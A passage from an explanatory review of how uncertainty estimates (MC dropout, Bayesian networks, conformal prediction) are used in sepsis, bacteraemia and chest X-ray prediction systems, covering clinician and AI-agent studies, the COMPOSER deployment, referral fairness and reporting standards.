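2. multiplies this slope by the standard deviation of the estimate and squares the result, which gives the approximate variance that the test would remove (with a correction for correlated tests);
3. averages the result over MC dropout passes;
4. recommends the test with the highest average.

For example, suppose a patient's lactate and creatinine are both missing. If the lactate estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 mmol/L and each extra mmol/L adds 8 percentage points to the predicted risk, the missing lactate contributes a standard deviation of 12 points. If the creatinine estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 mg/dL and each extra mg/dL adds 6 points, the missing creatinine contributes only 3 points, so lactate is the better test to order.

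In the first 15 hours, missing values contributed more variance than uncertainty in the network's weights, which MC dropout estimates. MC dropout alone would therefore have left out the main source of uncertainty for newly arrived patients. The comparison depends on the dropout rate, though.

Yin and colleagues tested the system on past records by hiding the laboratory results and revealing those it requested. The table gives the AUROC for sepsis when the system could request 8% of the measurements.

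| Dataset | Random choice of tests | SepsisLab's choice | All recorded results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.837 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.849 |
| Ohio State University | 0.811 | 0.929 | 0.934 |

A few well-chosen tests gave nearly the full benefit of all the recorded ones. Part of the gain over random choice came from a training method that makes the slopes more reliable and also improves the predictions. With ordinary training, the same way of choosing tests reached only 0.810 on MIMIC-III. When the system selected a test that nobody had done, the researchers used an estimate as the result, which a real hospital can't do.

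SepsisLab's criterion also differs slightly from the one in the decision argument, because it picks the test that most reduces the variance of the predicted risk, even if no plausible result would change the treatment. Weighting each test by the chance that its result moves the patient's predicted risk across the treatment threshold would fix this.

*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) reports what six clinicians thought of a prototype. All six disliked the sepsis alert already in their record system, and one said it usually came three or four hours after doctors had recognised the disease. They preferred the prototype, which plots the predicted risk with a shaded uncertainty range and shows how much each suggested test might narrow it. All six said they would use the suggestions, although some worried about the model's reliability and one about information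 overload.

Each session lasted about half an hour and used the records of ten patients from MIMIC-III, so the interviews show that clinicians understood the display, but they don't show whether it improves diagnosis. One clinician promised to order whatever tests would make the model's prediction more certain. That willingness is also a risk, because patients don't always need those tests.

### Emergency doctors and a bacteraemia model

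The best evidence from clinicians concerns bacteraemia, a bloodstream infection. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model*, recruited 20 emergency physicians in South Korea. Each physician read 100 past records, and two physicians read each of the 1,000 records in the study. For each record, they estimated the patient's risk, saw the model's predicted risk with a 95% interval and the features behind the prediction, and then estimated the risk again.

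The model was a Bayesian network with learned distributions over its weights, not MC dropout or an ensemble. Its intervals came from 25 random draws, so they aren't true confidence intervals, like the spreads described earlier. The researchers called a prediction uncertain if its interval included 5%, the risk below which a doctor might skip a blood culture. This definition fits the decision argument because a prediction counts as uncertain only when disagreement among the draws could change what the doctor does.

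| AUROC | Model alone | Physicians before | Physicians after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 patients | 0.770 | 0.639 | 0.703 |
| 585 with certain predictions | 0.794 | 0.649 | 0.710 |
| 415 with uncertain predictions | 0.616 | 0.567 | 0.593 |

Seeing the model's prediction raised the physicians' sensitivity (the share of bacteraemia cases they caught) from 84% to 90% at the 5% threshold, without increasing false alarms. They still did worse than the model alone, although they had less information than they would at a bedside.

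For the uncertain predictions, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. The model's predictions were much worse for these patients, so physicians had less to gain from them. The group also had only about 30 patients with bacteraemia, too few to rule out a real benefit. These explanations are simpler than supposing that physicians sensibly ignored the model when its interval was wide.

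The design can't show whether the intervals helped, because every physician saw them. A comparison group that saw the same predicted risks without intervals would have separated the effect of the intervals from the effect of the predictions. The physicians agreed that the intervals made the model more trustworthy, with an average rating of 4.1 out of 5, but greater trust is only an advantage if the intervals are accurate.

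### An AI agent as the decision-maker

Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) did make such a comparison in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, but the decision-maker was an AI agent and the data were chest X-rays. They trained a vision transformer on 137,593 X-rays to recognise eight findings, such as fluid around a lung, and ran it with 30 dropout passes. An agent built on the language model GPT-5.1 then had to accept each prediction or ask for a further check, such as a second reading by a radiologist.

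The agent worked through 500 cases under four conditions. It received the predictions either alone or with their MC dropout uncertainty, and either as raw numbers or as a warning that marked each finding as normal or elevated risk. A small statistical model, fitted on separate X-rays, assigned the warnings.

Adding MC dropout to the predicted probability raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.74 to 0.77, a small but statistically clear gain. This is one of the few direct tests of whether disagreement among the dropout predictions helps detect errors better than the predicted probability's closeness to 50% alone.

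The format made a bigger difference. The agent caught 63% of the classifier's errors when it was given predictions and uncertainty as raw numbers, and 79% when it was given the same information as a warning. A warning based on the predictions alone, without MC dropout, raised the share of errors caught by 11 percentage points over the raw predictions.

Hauke and colleagues then looked at the less reliable half of the findings, those with above-average spread across the dropout passes. The agent accepted a wrong prediction on 8.5% of these findings when given raw numbers and on 2.7% when given the warning. It also sent more of them for further checks, 84% compared with 66%. If the agent had accepted fewer predictions but the same proportion of them had been wrong, the 8.5% would have fallen to about 4.0%. So most of the improvement came from asking for more checks, and the rest from choosing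 better which predictions to accept.

The experiment didn't measure the burden of those extra checks. The results may also depend on the language model, since a newer one might make better use of raw numbers. Giving clinicians a clear warning seems sensible too, but this experiment doesn't show how they would respond to one.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

MC dropout and ensembles offer no guarantee about how often their intervals are right. Conformal prediction does, and it works with any model, including an ensemble. For a yes-or-no outcome, the simplest version has three steps:

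1. Set aside some patients whom the model didn't train on. Give each a score for how surprising the outcome was, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to it.
2. For a new patient, calculate the score that each possible outcome would have.
3. Report every outcome whose score would not be among the highest 5%.

If the new patient and the 99 set aside all come from the same source, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties), so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five. The reported set therefore contains the true outcome at least 95% of the time. This holds even for a bad model, though its set will be "dies or survives" for more patients.

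The 95% guarantee is an average over all patients. In the 48-hour mortality task, where 13.23% of patients die, the prediction sets could be correct for every survivor but only 62% of those who die, and still be correct for 95% of patients. Calibrating separately on deaths and survivors fixes this, but requires enough deaths in the calibration data. Sets that contain both outcomes are always correct, and they also count toward the 95%. If a fifth of patients get such a set, 6.25% of the single-outcome sets can be wrong even though 95% of all sets are correct.

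The argument also fails if new patients differ from the patients set aside for calibration. A conformal set therefore doesn't protect against a new disease or a change in how a hospital keeps records, unless someone recalibrates it on recent patients.

### COMPOSER

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, uses conformal prediction differently, to withhold predictions for unfamiliar records (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). A network first compresses the patient's record into a short vector. The system compares this vector with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it, and calculates what share of each set is at least as unusual as the new record. If the share is 5% or less for both sets, the system labels the record "indeterminate"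 and does not estimate the patient's risk.

If the reference sets were random samples of ordinary records, at most about 5% of ordinary records should fail the test. In intensive care, COMPOSER labelled 25–28% of the hours without sepsis and 12–14% of the hours with it as indeterminate. The researchers had selected reference records partly for having few missing values and accurate predictions, so a new record can fail just because it has more missing values or is harder to predict. The label is useful for filtering out unfamiliar or incomplete records, but it lacks conformal prediction's usual guarantee about how many ordinary records will fail.

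The filter rarely labelled every relevant hour indeterminate for a patient with sepsis. This happened to only 1.1% of these patients in the median patient group. In intensive care at a second hospital system, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary network. The share of alarms that were correct hardly changed (24.3% against 23.0%), which is strange because far fewer false alarms should have raised it a lot. COMPOSER also handles old measurements differently from the ordinary network, so the reduction in false alarms can't all be attributed to the filter.

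San Diego later used COMPOSER to alert nurses in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alerts, with an interval from 9.8% to 13.0%. That is about 22 fewer deaths than predicted.

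This is encouraging, because few prediction models of any kind have evidence about their effect on deaths. The study also found changes in care that could plausibly explain the benefit. More patients than expected received the full package of recommended sepsis care (53.4% against 48.4%), and patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately.

However, the estimate depends heavily on the predicted trend. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the actual fall was 0.8 percentage points. The other 1.1 points come from the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The reduction was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, and there was no comparison group from the same months. The researchers also didn't study harms to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

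The alerts may also have changed who counted as having sepsis. COMPOSER's developers define sepsis partly by whether staff order blood cultures and antibiotics, which an alert encourages. The departments recorded about 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. Counting more patients with milder illness would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no one. But the season could also explain the increase, and patients before and after the launch had similar organ function and lactate levels, so any such effect on the death rate is probably small.

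The study compared care with and without COMPOSER, so even if the alerts did save lives, it can't show what the indeterminate label contributed. Measuring that would require comparing COMPOSER with the same model giving a risk for every record.

### Workload and unequal referral

Uncertainty flags would add to the alerts that busy clinicians have to handle. One doctor interviewed about SepsisLab said that emergency physicians already face more than 20 interruptions an hour. COMPOSER's alerts were manageable, at about 235 a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and staff dismissed only 5.9% of them without a response. If a department sees 200 patients a day and spends ten minutes reviewing each of the most uncertain 10%, the reviews take more than three hours a day. Staff also need to know what to do when a patient is labelled "indeterminate." Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious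 how staff should treat such a patient differently from a low-risk one, and suggest ordering more tests when the cause is missing data.

Referral can also fall unevenly on different groups. Older patients tend to have a wider spread of predicted risks because their mean risk is higher, as in Dusenberry and colleagues' results. A hospital that refers everyone above a fixed standard deviation would therefore refer more of them, even if the networks have learned as much about younger patients. This may be right if the predictions for an older patient fall on both sides of a treatment threshold, but it shouldn't happen just because the standard deviation rises with mean risk.

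A more serious problem is that the score may find errors in one group and miss them in another. Suppose a model makes errors for 10% of patients in group 1 and 15% in group 2. After referral, the error rate among the remaining patients falls to 5% in group 1 but only to 14% in group 2. The overall error rate falls, but the gap between the groups grows from 5 percentage points to 9. Hospitals should therefore check each group's referral rate and the error rate among patients who weren't referred. They should also check how long referred patients wait, because a referral can lead to a doctor's review or only delay care.

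### What reporting standards ask for

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024 for studies of clinical prediction models, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for important groups of patients. Those who rebalanced outcomes in training should also explain how they recalibrated the risks, which would expose the inflated risks behind several results in earlier sections. But a confidence interval around an AUROC describes a whole test set, and no item on the checklist requires an uncertainty estimate for each patient.

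Riley and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* in 2025 that developers should also examine how uncertain individual risk estimates are. This would be an improvement, because Dusenberry and colleagues' 200 networks would all have passed a check of average performance.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction software as a medical device, and considers both false positives and false negatives when it weighs benefits against risks. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks developers for results in relevant groups of patients and the statistical uncertainty of those results. As with TRIPOD+AI, a developer could provide this information for a model that gives each patient a single risk, without an estimate of its uncertainty.

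### The missing trials

No published prospective trial appears to have tested whether MC dropout or a deep ensemble, applied to a model of patient records, improves clinicians' decisions or patients' health. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies, in which MC dropout was the most common method. Of these, 24 used medical images, five concerned the properties of molecules, and one made predictions from patients' clinical data. The studies rarely used uncertainty to help clinicians or patients decide how far to trust a model. SepsisLab's developers were still recruiting clinicians for a usability evaluation when they published their results in 2024.

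A useful trial would randomly assign clinicians to see the mean risk alone, the mean risk with a warning based on disagreement among the ensemble members or dropout passes, or the mean risk with a warning based only on how close that risk is to the treatment threshold. The third group matters most because a single network can provide its warning without extra training or dropout passes. The trial would need to count tests, delays and reviews as well as correct decisions, because a system can prevent almost any error by the model if it refers enough patients.
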